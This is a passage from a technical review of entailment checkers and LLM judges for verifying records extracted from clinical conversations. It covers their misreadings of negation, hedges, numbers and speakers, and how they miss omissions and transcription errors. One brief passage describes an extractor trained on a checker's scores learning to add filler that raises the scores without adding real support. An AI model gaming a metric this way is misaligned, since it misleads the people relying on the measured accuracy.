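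These labels resemble entailment, contradiction and neutral, but "Not Supported" also covers statements that are only partly right. For example, one summary said doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock, but the record showed they had done so for a procedure. VeriFact correctly labeled the statement "Not Supported". An entailment check should catch the same kind of error in a field that combines a treatment with its reason.

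The researchers tested VeriFact on descriptions of hospital stays for 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, and the majority label became the reference, with further review where all three disagreed. For descriptions written by a language model, the results were:

| Unit checked | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
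| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, but the figures they compare, 92.7% for VeriFact and 88.5% for clinicians, refer to different units. On atomic claims alone, the advantage almost disappears. VeriFact's score also measures agreement with a majority vote of clinicians, while the clinicians' score measures agreement with one another. A majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so a clinician would probably agree with the majority more often than with one colleague.

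Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how many errors VeriFact catches, because most statements in the model-written descriptions were supported. A checker that accepted everything would score well on such text. The clinicians often disagreed on the difficult cases, where a statement may be wrong. When at least one clinician chose "Not Supported" for a statement in a model-written description, their agreement was only 31% to 34%. The "correct" labels for these statements are therefore less certain than the headline results suggest.

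VeriFact did worse on descriptions written by the hospital's own doctors. Even with the two negative labels merged, its labels matched the reference on only 79.2% of atomic claims and 78.5% of sentences. The doctors had talked to the patients and seen documents missing from the dataset, so much of what they wrote had no support in the premise, as with the therapists' notes. VeriFact also tended to label such statements "Not Supported" when clinicians had chosen "Not Addressed", so a reviewer can't rely on its label to tell a conflict from new information.

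Results improved as the system retrieved more statements from the record, and were still improving at 50. How the system presented the statements made little difference. Sorting them by date worked no better than sorting them by relevance, so the researchers suspected that the judge was insensitive to time. That would be a serious weakness for checking a medication list, because years of older notes can outnumber the one that records a change. VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, including old errors that clinicians have since corrected elsewhere.

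Splitting the text can introduce errors. One description listed several tests and then the conditions they had ruled out. The model turned this into the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes, which makes no medical sense. But about a fifth of the whole sentences from doctors' descriptions were too vague or incomplete to check, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims. Extracted fields avoid many of the splitting errors because the schema has already divided the information.

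### A poor result on clinical trial summaries

The LLM judges in these studies are far larger than a typical entailment model. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested a small entailment model, DeBERTa-v3-small, with much less success. Three language models wrote 1,800 summaries of clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The entailment model compared each sentence of a summary with the trial's entry in a public registry, and the summary's score was the average entailment probability.

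One annotator rated 51 of the summaries for six aspects of faithfulness. The correlation between the entailment score and the overall rating was only 0.304, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relationship. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.53. The most common problem was unsupported claims, which an entailment check is supposed to find, but the score's correlation with the ratings for that problem was −0.058, which is effectively zero.

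Williams's explanation is that NLI measures whether a sentence is consistent with the source, so a plausible invention can still score well. But the correct NLI label for such an invention is neutral, so the high score is more a failure of this model than a limit of the task.

The scoring method may be partly responsible, because an average over a whole summary can hide a single invented sentence. The NLI model also seems to have often failed to detect support, since the average entailment probabilities for the three language models' summaries were only 0.16 to 0.25. The registry entries mix several kinds of information, including tables of results in text form, unlike the short sentences in most NLI training data.

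The contradiction score is even harder to interpret. It correlated most strongly with the ratings for selective reporting, and that correlation was positive. A higher rating meant a more balanced summary, so summaries with more apparent contradictions tended to be rated as more balanced. Perhaps balanced summaries mention more negative findings, which the model misclassifies as contradictions, but the study doesn't test this.

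These results show that a small off-the-shelf model can produce scores that look reasonable and still miss the main type of error. Williams used the same score to evaluate a new way of writing the summaries and found a statistically significant gain of 0.0125. Because the score tracks unsupported claims poorly, such a small gain is weak evidence that the new summaries contained fewer of them. The results don't rule out checking one field at a time against a conversation.

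### The nearest comparison with and without a filter

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, measured the effect of withholding doubtful sentences from clinical summaries. Their method, ClinTrace, uses attention instead of entailment. Attention is the set of numerical weights a language model gives to the parts of the source as it writes. ClinTrace treats a sentence as well grounded if these weights concentrate on particular source sentences, and as doubtful if they are spread thinly.

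The researchers summarised radiology reports and conversations between doctors and patients. With HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a small medical model, 61.7% of 3,000 summary sentences were fully supported. Withholding the 20% with the lowest scores raised the share to 72.6%. These figures imply that about 490 of the 600 withheld sentences were faulty and about 110 were fully supported, which gives an error recall of about 43% and a false alarm rate of about 6%.

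The method worked much worse with a general-purpose model, Qwen3-8B. The method's scores separated good sentences from bad ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.586, while a simple measure of text similarity reached 0.697. The labels in both tests came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers checked only 100 of them by hand. ClinTrace also needs access to the model's attention weights, which commercial providers don't normally offer.

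A similar experiment on extracted fields would be fairly easy to run with SIMORD, whose annotations already show which orders belong in each record.

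## Which wordings do entailment models misread?

Entailment models sometimes accept a field because its words appear in the conversation, even though the speaker was only repeating someone else's opinion or describing something that might happen. They also sometimes flag correct fields when the speaker worded the same fact differently. Most of the evidence comes from individual examples and tests on other kinds of text, so it doesn't show how often each mistake occurs in extracted records.

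### Thirty everyday sentences

De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, had two language models extract facts from 30 sentences, including facts that a sentence only implied. Students and crowdworkers judged whether each fact was stated, could be deduced or was wrong. The researchers then turned the facts into short sentences with fixed templates, and an entailment model, DeBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI, compared each one with the original sentence. The table shows how often entailment was the most probable label:

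| Sentences and extractor | Stated facts | Deducible facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, GPT-4o mini | 95% | 58% | 86% |
| Social situations, Mistral Large 2 | 85% | 17% | 0% |
| Short factual sentences, GPT-4o mini | 97% | 72% | 64% |
| Short factual sentences, Mistral Large 2 | 97% | 39% | 18% |

The model recognised most of the stated facts. It accepted between none and 86% of the wrong facts, depending on the group, but the groups seem to be tiny, since the unrounded figure, 85.7%, is what six out of seven would give. The rates are therefore of little use for predicting error recall. De Santis and colleagues also read through the mismatches and found four recurring mistakes, which are more useful to know about. They involve second-hand claims, expected events, malformed statements and "even though" clauses.

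### Second-hand statements

In one of the sentences, Kai wants Robin to like her outfit, and Robin says that she loves it. The entailment model gave a high probability to "Robin loves outfit", which people had marked as wrong because Robin may just have been polite. It also accepted "girl steals" for a sentence in which a sales associate only accused a girl of stealing. The model apparently matches the claim and gives too little weight to the verb that introduces it, such as "said" or "accused".

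Everything in a conversation is something that somebody said, so this mistake has to be defined more narrowly here, as accepting a claim that the speaker passes on without endorsing it. A patient who says "I have chest pain" does support the field "chest pain: present", but "My sister thinks I have asthma" does not support "The patient has asthma". Diagnoses and allergies are especially prone to this mistake, since patients often repeat what relatives or earlier doctors told them.

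The language models that extracted the two facts about Robin and the girl had also classified them as stated. An entailment check can't catch an extractor's mistake if the checker makes the same one.

Larger models also give a lot of weight to what a speaker asserts. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, wrote ten short cases in which a clinician makes a diagnosis that the findings don't support. Six language models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to judge whether the patient had that condition or a better-supported one. Their accuracy ranged from 8% to 33%. When asked directly whether the findings supported the diagnosis, o3 and Gemini were right at least 98% of the time.

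This is a poor result for clinical reasoning, but not necessarily for checking a record. If a doctor tells a patient that they have sepsis, the conversation supports "doctor's diagnosis: sepsis" even if the doctor is mistaken. The slot's name has to specify whose judgement it records, because two reasonable checkers could disagree about a slot called only "diagnosis".

### Plans and conditions

The entailment model in the study by De Santis and colleagues accepted that "The man anticipated cold weather on his trip" entails that the man experienced cold weather. A model could make the same mistake with the scan field in the invented call, because the patient's remark and the hypothesis both mention the doctor, the order and the scan, and differ only in "would", "if" and the tense. Referrals, prescriptions and appointments carry the same risk, because people discuss them before anyone arranges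 them.

Language models have trouble with this distinction too. In preliminary tests by De Santis and colleagues, various models were right only about 65% of the time when asked whether a sentence presented an event as having happened, so an LLM judge may also miss the scan error.

Models can also ignore conditions that limit a claim. *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on 279 pairs based on abstracts from a mathematics journal. In one pair, the premise was that something was known "in the nilpotent case", a special case, and the hypothesis was that it was not known. Models ignored the condition and chose contradiction, although the correct label was neutral. In another pair, the premise was a claim about magnetic monopoles and the hypothesis was the same claim about monopoles in general. None of the first five models chose neutral.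 In a medical conversation, the equivalent error could turn "I get chest pain when I run" into a record of chest pain with no mention of running.

Neutral pairs were the hardest for most of the models. Claude 3 labelled 6.5% of them as entailment, GPT-4 10.8% and Llama 3 16.1%. These errors are more serious for a field check than labelling a neutral pair as a contradiction, because they let an unsupported field pass without a flag. All three models are now old, and the test used mathematical prose, which is very different from a phone call.

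### "Might" and "probably"

"It might be asthma" should not pass as support for "The patient has asthma." The speaker makes the claim personally, but with doubt that the field leaves out. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 language models on inferences between degrees of certainty, using 14,320 yes/no questions. The questions covered both valid inferences, such as from "probably" to "might", and invalid ones, such as from "probably" to "certainly".

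The researchers calculated accuracy separately for questions with a correct answer of yes and those with a correct answer of no, and used the lower of the two as the model's score. A model that always answers yes therefore scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance, and most tended to give the same answer whatever the question. Most of the models had downloadable weights, and only a few were commercial ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the strongest current models may do better.

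A field check misses errors if the model leans towards yes and raises false alarms if it leans towards no. Developers can avoid part of the problem by adding a slot for "suspected" conditions to the schema, so that the extractor doesn't have to choose between recording suspected asthma as fact and leaving it out.

### Shared words

The entailment model used by De Santis and colleagues gave a high entailment probability to the unfinished sentence "Bar is at". An extractor had produced an incomplete fact, and the template had turned it into this sentence, whose words also appeared in the premise. The same could happen to a medication field with a blank value, but software can easily reject empty values before the check.

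A grammatical sentence about the wrong person is harder to catch. In the invented call, only the patient's brother has chest pain. If the extractor had written "chest pain: present" for the patient, almost every word of "The patient has chest pain" would still have a match in that part of the call. Family history and symptom fields are the most likely to be affected, along with any record of a call about a child or an elderly parent.

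One cause is the training data. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis that uses only the premise's words usually follows from it, so a model can score well by counting shared words. HANS, a 2019 test set, checks for this shortcut with pairs such as "The nurse called the patient" and "The patient called the nurse". Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, labelled most of the misleading pairs as entailment.

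HANS is outdated as a test of current models, but later models still showed a milder form of the problem. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five checkers, including GPT-4 Turbo and three models built for this task. It grouped claims by the share of their two-word sequences that also appeared in the source. For summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that shared few words with the source. None of the five is a leading model today, so the size of the effect may have changed.

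Around 2018, researchers found that some models could use another shortcut, often predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. For example, if the crowdworkers who write false captions tend to add "not" or "nobody", a model can learn to treat those words as signs of contradiction. This would be a problem for every record field that says a symptom is absent.

Later language models seem largely free of this problem. When de Paiva and colleagues replaced every premise with the same unrelated sentence, four models, each with at least 27 billion parameters, correctly labelled 96% to 100% of the hypotheses neutral. This doesn't show that the small entailment models many checks still use are free of the problem.

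### "Even though"

One sentence in the 30-sentence study reads "Even though she had homework to do that night, Jesse helped Skylar study." The sentence states that Jesse had homework, yet the entailment model gave "Jesse has to do homework" a high contradiction score. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the model treated the rest of the sentence as denying the "even though" clause. It may also have failed to distinguish having homework from doing it.

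This mistake produces false alarms. A patient who says "Even though I take metoprolol, my heart still races" has confirmed the medication, but the check could flag it as contradicted. If the patient in the invented call had said "Even though my brother has chest pain, I feel fine", the check could also have flagged the correct field about the brother. The evidence is a single example, so it justifies testing the wording but little more.

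### Negation and "denies"

A checker that misses a "not" in the conversation can accept a symptom the patient ruled out, and if it misses a "not" in the hypothesis, it can flag a correct field such as "chest pain: absent". KNSE, which fills symptom fields from Chinese consultations, also did worse on denied and unknown symptoms than on confirmed ones.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent language models still make mistakes with negation. They added negations to questions from six benchmarks, producing questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model (about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna). Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more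 confident in it.

These questions are odd, and a person might also mistake the "not" for a typo. An LLM judge has an easier task, because it is given the transcript and a natural question. So although the study shows that negation remains a weak point, it doesn't measure how many denied symptoms a judge would get wrong.

Results on logical arguments are better. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models with overall accuracy above 90% mostly handled negation well, while weaker models were unpredictable. GPT-4o was one exception among the stronger models, falling to chance or below on three types of argument when the prompt contained no worked examples.

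The wording of the question put to the judge can also cause errors. Hasan and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 64 percentage points between negated and non-negated versions of questions with the same content. Asking "Does the conversation support this statement?" is safer than asking whether the statement is incorrect.

None of these studies measured the verb "denies", which is standard in clinical notes. "Patient denies chest pain" contains no negative word. In everyday English a denial often suggests that someone has made an accusation, but clinicians read it as the patient saying no. A model trained mainly on general text may well label "The patient does not have chest pain" neutral, which would be a false alarm. The word is less common in transcripts than in notes, but an extractor that imitates clinical style may put it in the record. The template should then replace it with plain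 wording.

### Numbers, units and dates

A model that relies on overall text similarity can miss the difference between "The patient takes 50 mg" and "The patient takes 25 mg". It can also miss that "14 days" and "two weeks" mean the same thing. Such errors can affect doses, lab values, dates and the duration of symptoms.

The most extensive test of this kind is based on NLI4CT, a set of 2,400 statements about breast cancer trials. Experts labelled each statement as entailed or contradicted by a trial report. For a 2024 competition, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, edited the test statements to see whether a system's answers would change when they should and stay the same when they should not. One original statement gives the length of a treatment as 14 days, which is correct:

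| Edit | Result | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Other words, still 14 days | Entailment |
| Number reworded | 2 weeks | Entailment |
| Definition added | An unrelated medical definition comes first | Entailment |
| Meaning changed | An entire year | Contradiction |
| Number changed | 3 hours | Contradiction |

Two scores summarise the results. Faithfulness is the share of originally correct answers that change as they should when an edit reverses the correct label. Consistency is the share of answers that stay the same when an edit keeps the meaning. Across 25 systems, faithfulness averaged 0.72 and consistency 0.67.

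Little of this showed in accuracy on the original statements. One system based on BART had an F1 of 0.66 on them but a faithfulness of 0.03, so it almost never detected that an edit had reversed the meaning. The five systems based on DeBERTa and the two based on GPT-4 had almost the same average F1 (0.76 and 0.77), but their average faithfulness was 0.76 and 0.91 respectively.

The benchmark provides limited evidence about numbers, because only 500 of the 5,000 edited test statements involve a numerical edit and the published results aren't broken down by type of edit. It also has no neutral label, so it doesn't test fields that nobody mentioned, such as "allergies: none". Almost half of the edits that preserve meaning add a definition that the trial report doesn't support, so a strict checker could reasonably reject the whole statement and lose points on consistency.

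The 2025 study by Jullien and colleagues also includes items about doses, on which accuracy averaged only 4%. But these items test whether a model recognises a dangerous prescription, such as a full dose of the diabetes drug metformin for someone with severe kidney disease. A field check doesn't need that knowledge. If the patient says they take 1,000 mg twice a day, the check only has to confirm that the record matches, whether or not the dose is safe.

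Reading dates correctly is also not enough if the check keeps only the highest score, because it then misses retractions.

### Everyday words for medical terms

Patients say "water pill" where the record has "diuretic", and "get winded on the stairs" where it has "exertional dyspnoea". Here different words carry the same meaning, which is the reverse of the problem with the brother's chest pain, and the likely result is a false alarm.

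No study here measures this on patients' own speech, but two findings are consistent with it. Godbole and Jia saw checkers reject heavily paraphrased claims that the source supported. Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024) examined the errors of their NLI4CT competition system, which used a general language model without further training. They report in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* that it tended to rely on simple shortcuts, especially when an edit changed the wording but kept the meaning.

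Keeping the speaker's wording next to the standard value, as suggested earlier for doses, also works here. The checker compares "takes a water pill" with the call, and a medical dictionary maps "water pill" to "diuretic". The dictionary can be wrong too, but its errors are the same each time, so someone can find and fix them.

### Scores that rise without more support

A score that depends on word overlap and phrasing can rise while the evidence stays the same. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this on six methods for checking summaries, including the trained version of SummaC, which uses an entailment model, and an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini. They added short phrases containing no facts to the summaries. For SummaC and three specialised models, this raised scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting a real error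 did, although SummaC's own score didn't rise at all when people corrected the errors.

In one example, chosen because the effect was large, adding a filler phrase raised the score of a dubious claim about water from 0.005 to 0.49. Two of the specialised models also often scored a sentence lower when it was reworded with "not" but kept its meaning. GPT-4 wrote these rewordings, and the researchers accept that it may occasionally have introduced a real error.

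Filler is unlikely to turn up by accident in a field with a fixed template and a short list of values, but it is more likely in free-text fields. An extractor trained on the checker's scores is also more likely to produce filler, because training rewards whatever raises those scores. If a developer uses the same checker to train the extractor and to measure its accuracy, the measured accuracy may rise even though human reviewers find no improvement.

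The LLM judge was much steadier. It gave corrected summaries higher scores, and filler barely changed its scores, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it encyclopaedia articles altered to contradict real-world facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. This effect is small and matters most for unusual facts, such as a patient taking a drug for something other than its normal use.

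Comparing extractors by their entailment scores has a related flaw, which is visible in work on fact-checking articles. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, present PrimeFacts, a collection of evidence from such articles. Language models rewrote sentences so that they made sense on their own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. An entailment model then tested whether each rewrite still implied the original sentence. Because a plain copy passes this test easily, the researchers also calculated a score that penalises copying:

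score = average of E × (1 − O)

E is the entailment probability, and O is the share of the rewrite's words that appear in the original. A near-copy with an E of 0.95 and an O of 0.96 scores only 0.038.

| Model | Average entailment | Score with copying penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | 0.21 |

Qwen3-14B's rewrites had the highest entailment because they changed the original sentences the least. They were only slightly easier to find in a search than the originals, while Llama 3.3 70B's rewrites were much easier to find.

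The entailment model was correct here, since a copy implies the original. Copying is also harmless in a record meant to preserve the speaker's words. But choosing between two extractors by average entailment would favour the one that pastes phrases from the transcript over the one that fills the slots with usable values.

### Training, contrast tests and rules

Training on more varied examples may reduce misreadings. In the NLI4CT competition, systems trained on additional data scored on average 0.13 higher for faithfulness and 0.06 higher for consistency than the others. However, some teams had created edits much like those in the test, and Jullien and colleagues warn that those teams' systems may not cope with new kinds of edit.

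Training on adversarial data, which people write to fool models, may not help either. One DeBERTa system trained on several extra NLI datasets, including an adversarial one, had a faithfulness of 0.67. Another DeBERTa system without extra data reached 0.79 with the same F1. The two systems may have differed in other ways, so the extra data may not have caused the lower score.

Liu and Thoma (2024), in *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, also found that their language model was considerably more faithful when it wrote out its reasoning before answering than when it gave only a label. Taking a majority vote over several such answers added less than one percentage point to faithfulness. For negation, Yoon and colleagues propose a training method that requires a larger correction when the model was more confident in its original answer. This method reduced failures and damaged the model's other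 abilities less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Whatever the model, a developer can borrow the idea behind NLI4CT and write contrast tests for their own schema. Each test pairs something a speaker might say with one hypothesis that should pass and a similar one that should not:

| The patient says | Should pass | Should be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "The doctor would order a scan if the cough isn't gone by Friday." | The doctor may order a scan. | The doctor has ordered a scan. |
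| "My brother has chest pain, but I don't." | The patient's brother has chest pain. | The patient has chest pain. |
| "My sister thinks I have asthma." | The patient's sister suspects asthma. | The patient has asthma. |
| "I've been coughing for two weeks." | The cough has lasted 14 days. | The cough has lasted two months. |
| "I take a water pill." | The patient takes a diuretic. | The patient takes a sleeping pill. |

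A few dozen test pairs for each type of field would show which wordings a checker misreads. The results should stay separate for each type, because a good average can hide a complete failure on doses. The pairs should also stay out of the training data, or they will no longer be a valid test.

Numbers are the best candidates for separate rules. Software can convert the field's number and unit and look for the same quantity in the matching passage. It would match "14 days" with "two weeks" and reject 25 mg where the speaker said 50 mg. It would also wrongly reject 25 mg where the speaker said "half of a 50 mg tablet", unless the extractor had kept those words.

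Rules for negation and uncertainty are cruder. They can flag a field for human review when it states a plain fact but a word such as "not", "denies", "if", "might" or "thinks" appears near the matching words in the conversation. Such a rule would catch the scan field, but it would also flag many correct fields, because "if" and "not" are common in ordinary speech. If it looked only for the symptom's name, it would miss a bare "No" in answer to a question. None of these studies tested such rules on extracted fields. Running them first on high-risk slots, such as medications and orders, would keep the number of extra flags manageable.

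## Which errors would pass even a perfect entailment check?

A checker that never misjudged whether a conversation supports a sentence would flag the metoprolol, scan and allergy fields from the invented call and accept the other two. The record would still have a serious gap, because none of its five fields mentions the cough that made the patient call. The checker would also accept a drug name that the speech recogniser transcribed wrongly, or a value in the wrong slot if the hypothesis doesn't name the slot. Some fields would have no agreed right answer, because people disagree about what counts as support.

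### Missing fields and the reverse check

The ordinary check tests only what the extractor wrote, so it cannot detect a missing fact. A reverse check starts from the conversation. One model lists the facts that the speakers established, without seeing the record, and a checker then tests whether the record entails each fact. For the invented call, the list would include "The patient has a cough", which the record does not entail. Dušek and Kasner also compared text and data in both directions, but here the list should contain only facts that belong in the record, because a useful record leaves out most of a conversation.

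Asking a language model whether anything is missing works poorly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took medical notes that they had repaired to match their transcripts, and made flawed copies that each omitted, added or altered one fact. Eight versions of an LLM judge scored the notes against the transcripts. Counting ties as half, the judges scored the flawed copy below the repaired note in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission, where 50% is chance. Judges from a second model family did somewhat better on omissions but had the same weakness.

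Two versions of the reverse check did better:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls to list, grade and check facts | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| One call that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The first method lists about 39 facts per consultation, grades their importance and flags the note if a critical one is missing. Reviewers can see which fact is missing, whereas the second method returns only a score. An ordinary one-call judge costs about half a cent. The reverse check costs roughly ten or a hundred times as much, and even the better version missed almost two thirds of the omissions.

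Perfect entailment judgements would not solve the problem of omissions, because someone still has to decide which facts matter. When Fox and colleagues also flagged notes for missing facts of medium importance, the first method caught 59.0% of the omissions but flagged 35.7% of the complete notes. Two models that graded importance without written criteria barely agreed (kappa 0.177), while a different pair with a written rubric reached 0.662. For extracted records, a schema can partly settle which facts matter in advance by marking the slots that need an answer.

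Clinicians' notes are an unreliable reference for what a record should contain. Researchers audited 98 notes from two collections and found that every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript. In the larger collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts.

Both methods almost always missed the omission when a fact was left out of its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. The first flagged none of 57 such notes and the second flagged four. Someone who reads the whole note may still find the fact, but software that reads only the allergy slot will miss an allergy recorded elsewhere. A reverse check on a structured record should therefore compare each fact with its own slot. The study tested only prose notes, so it doesn't show how well this would work.

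Real notes were also harder to check than the constructed ones. On 261 notes from commercial products, the false alarm rates rose to 22.4% and 44.2%. After the researchers reset the threshold of the one-call method, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a known omission and 5.2% of the others.

A reverse check also can't recover facts that nobody said. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared AI-drafted notes with clinicians' notes from 3,000 real primary care visits, and a language model assigned a cause to each missing fact. Only 14.9% of the missing facts were in the transcript but dropped by the drafting model, so a reverse check could find them. Another 32.9% were only in the patient's chart, and 32.0% were measurements or examination findings that nobody had spoken.

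### Misheard words

An entailment check on a phone call normally uses the transcript, not the audio. Cohen and colleagues simulated a transcription error that changes losartan, a blood pressure drug, to lorazepam, a sedative. If the extractor copies "lorazepam" into the medication list, the transcript supports the field, so even a perfect check accepts it.

In their audit, transcription errors explained only 0.8% of the missing facts. But the audit covered only missing facts, not wrong ones, and the model that assigned the causes read the same automatic transcripts, so it may have overlooked misheard words that looked plausible.

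In *FormBharo*, Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026) measured how transcription affects a completed form. FormBharo is a voice agent that enrols Hindi-speaking mothers in a health programme by phone. A language model extracts the answers, and ordinary software validates them and chooses the next question. Five women recorded scripted answers to a 12-field form under four conditions: ideal, with background noise, at different distances from the microphone, and at different speaking speeds. The researchers combined 380 recordings into 960 simulated calls.

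They ran 11 language models on correct transcripts and on the output of three speech recognisers. Per-turn extraction is the share of turns that the model handled correctly, and form completion is the share of fields that were correct at the end of the call. The table gives the median across the models, with the median change from correct transcripts in percentage points:

| Recogniser | Per-turn extraction | Change | Form completion | Change |
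|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 97.29% | −0.42 | 91.84% | −7.38 |
| Saaras v3 | 94.52% | −3.14 | 90.74% | −7.67 |
| Nova-3 | 95.16% | −3.14 | 85.50% | −13.56 |

Dalmia and colleagues attribute the larger drop in form completion to errors that accumulate over a call. A developer who tested only single turns with Scribe v2 would have seen almost no loss of accuracy. The ranking of the models changed too. GPT-5.5 had the best per-turn accuracy on correct transcripts (99.79%), but with Scribe v2 it completed 89.37% of fields correctly, below the median.

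The software corrected some errors. With correct transcripts, Gemini 3 Flash handled only 95.96% of turns correctly but still completed every field, because its only mistake was returning numbers as text, which the software converted. The software also requires ten digits in a phone number and rejects future birth dates. Such rules can catch a missing digit without using the transcript, but they can't catch a wrong but plausible digit.

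FormBharo has no entailment check, so the study doesn't show how many of these errors such a check would accept. The check would accept a value that the extractor copied from a wrong transcript, but it could flag one that the extractor made up from garbled text. GLM-5.1 lost 41 percentage points of form completion with Scribe v2, while most other models handled the same transcripts well, so misheard words don't explain every loss. Real calls are probably harder, since the scripted callers never gave a wrong or partial answer or corrected themselves.

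### The right value in the wrong place

A hypothesis can be true while the field is wrong, like the earlier "The dose is 25 mg", which doesn't name the drug.

*MediTOD* (Saley, Saha and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who has had a sore throat for four days and a fever for two. A flat record would list two symptoms and two onset times without showing which time belongs to which symptom. A checker could correctly accept all four entries, and a program reading the record could still give the fever the wrong start date. The paper's schema therefore stores each onset under its symptom and keeps the patient's own medical history apart from the family's. A template can then produce "The patient's fever began two days ago". If the extractor had swapped the times, the sentence would read "four days ago", and a perfect check would flag it.

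Extractors do make such mistakes. Llama 3 8B, the best model in the main test, had an F1 of only 0.71 for extracting details from patients' answers, even after training on similar conversations. The models sometimes attached a detail to the wrong symptom. These models are from 2024, and current ones may do better.

Putting an accurate statement in the wrong section of a note can change its meaning. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a separate audit of three commercial AI scribes, found that two of the products had written physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note described the rash under "physical examination". "The patient has a rash" would pass a check against that call, but "The clinician examined the patient and saw a rash" would not, so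 the template for an examination slot has to mention the examination.

Codes carry a similar risk, because an extractor that returns a code with its own label may get the label right but the code wrong. The template should therefore use the code's official description.

Language models are unreliable at choosing diagnosis codes. Cohen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the official descriptions of one to five randomly chosen codes and asked for the codes. Its F1 was 43.8 out of 100, while a method that looked up candidate codes in an index of descriptions reached 69.8. In one near miss, the model gave M54.50 instead of M54.5. Both codes refer to low back pain, so a patient's complaint would support either, and choosing between them requires the coding rules rather than an entailment check.

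### Denied, unknown or never asked

A perfect check has less to say about an empty allergy field than about "allergies: none". The empty field can mean that nobody asked, that the patient didn't know, or that the extractor missed the answer. The first two cases call for different actions, because a nurse can simply ask the question in one but may need old records or a test in the other. The record should therefore have a separate value for each:

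| In the conversation | Correct value | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "No, I don't have any allergies." | none | Test "The patient has no allergies." |
| "I'm not sure if I'm allergic to anything." | unknown | Test "The patient does not know whether they have allergies." |
| Nobody mentions allergies | not asked | Search the whole conversation for the topic |

The value "unknown" records something the patient said, so an ordinary entailment check can test it. FormBharo records such answers separately for optional questions, which stops the agent from asking again. "Not asked" is a claim about the whole conversation, so no single passage can support it, and one overlooked question makes it wrong.

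Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, tested how well language models make these distinctions. Two nurses marked which checklist items came up in 203 artificial conversations where one nurse hands patients over to another, and the researchers kept only the labels both nurses agreed on. GPT-5.2 with an automatically improved prompt reached an F1 of 0.85 across the checklist and 0.89 for allergies.

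Performance varied a lot by item. The model found only 53% of the handovers that discussed infusions, and it never correctly detected a discussion of critical monitoring, though few of the roughly 50 test conversations contained one. A system that recorded every undetected item as "not asked" would therefore be wrong about some conversations. Conway and colleagues also point out that an undetected item isn't necessarily an omission, because not every handover needs every item. They recommend separate labels for "detected", "not detected" and "requires verification".

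The opposite error may be more dangerous. When the model reported that the nurses had discussed allergies, it was wrong about one time in nine, and a nurse who trusts such a report may not ask about them.

The model was fairly good at detecting when speakers said they didn't know something, as in "I don't know his allergies", with an F1 of 0.84. The test set had few such statements, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 1.00. The result doesn't cover questions that never came up in the conversation.

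### When people disagree about what counts as support

Whether a checker is perfect depends on how support is defined, and published definitions differ. *MediTOD* maps everyday wording to standard medical concepts, so "difficulty breathing" and "shortness of breath" both become "dyspnea". Under that definition, a supported field can use different words from the patient's for the same thing. Under a looser definition, it can also state a conclusion that a clinician would reasonably draw from what the patient said.

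Stricter rules reject such conclusions. *Averaging Bias* (2026), which studies summaries in general, uses a prompt that accepts a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every claim in it. The prompt allows paraphrase but rejects doubtful sentences. The annotation guidelines in *MedCite* (2025), which covers citations in medical text, require explicit support for every key term. If the source mentions only a class of treatments, a statement about one treatment in that class is at best "partially supported". Chung and colleagues were similarly strict, labelling even partially supported statements "Not Supported".

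The table applies a loose and a strict rule to three invented statements:

| The patient says | Field | Reasonable inference counts | Only direct support counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have difficulty breathing." | dyspnoea: present | Pass | Pass, as a paraphrase |
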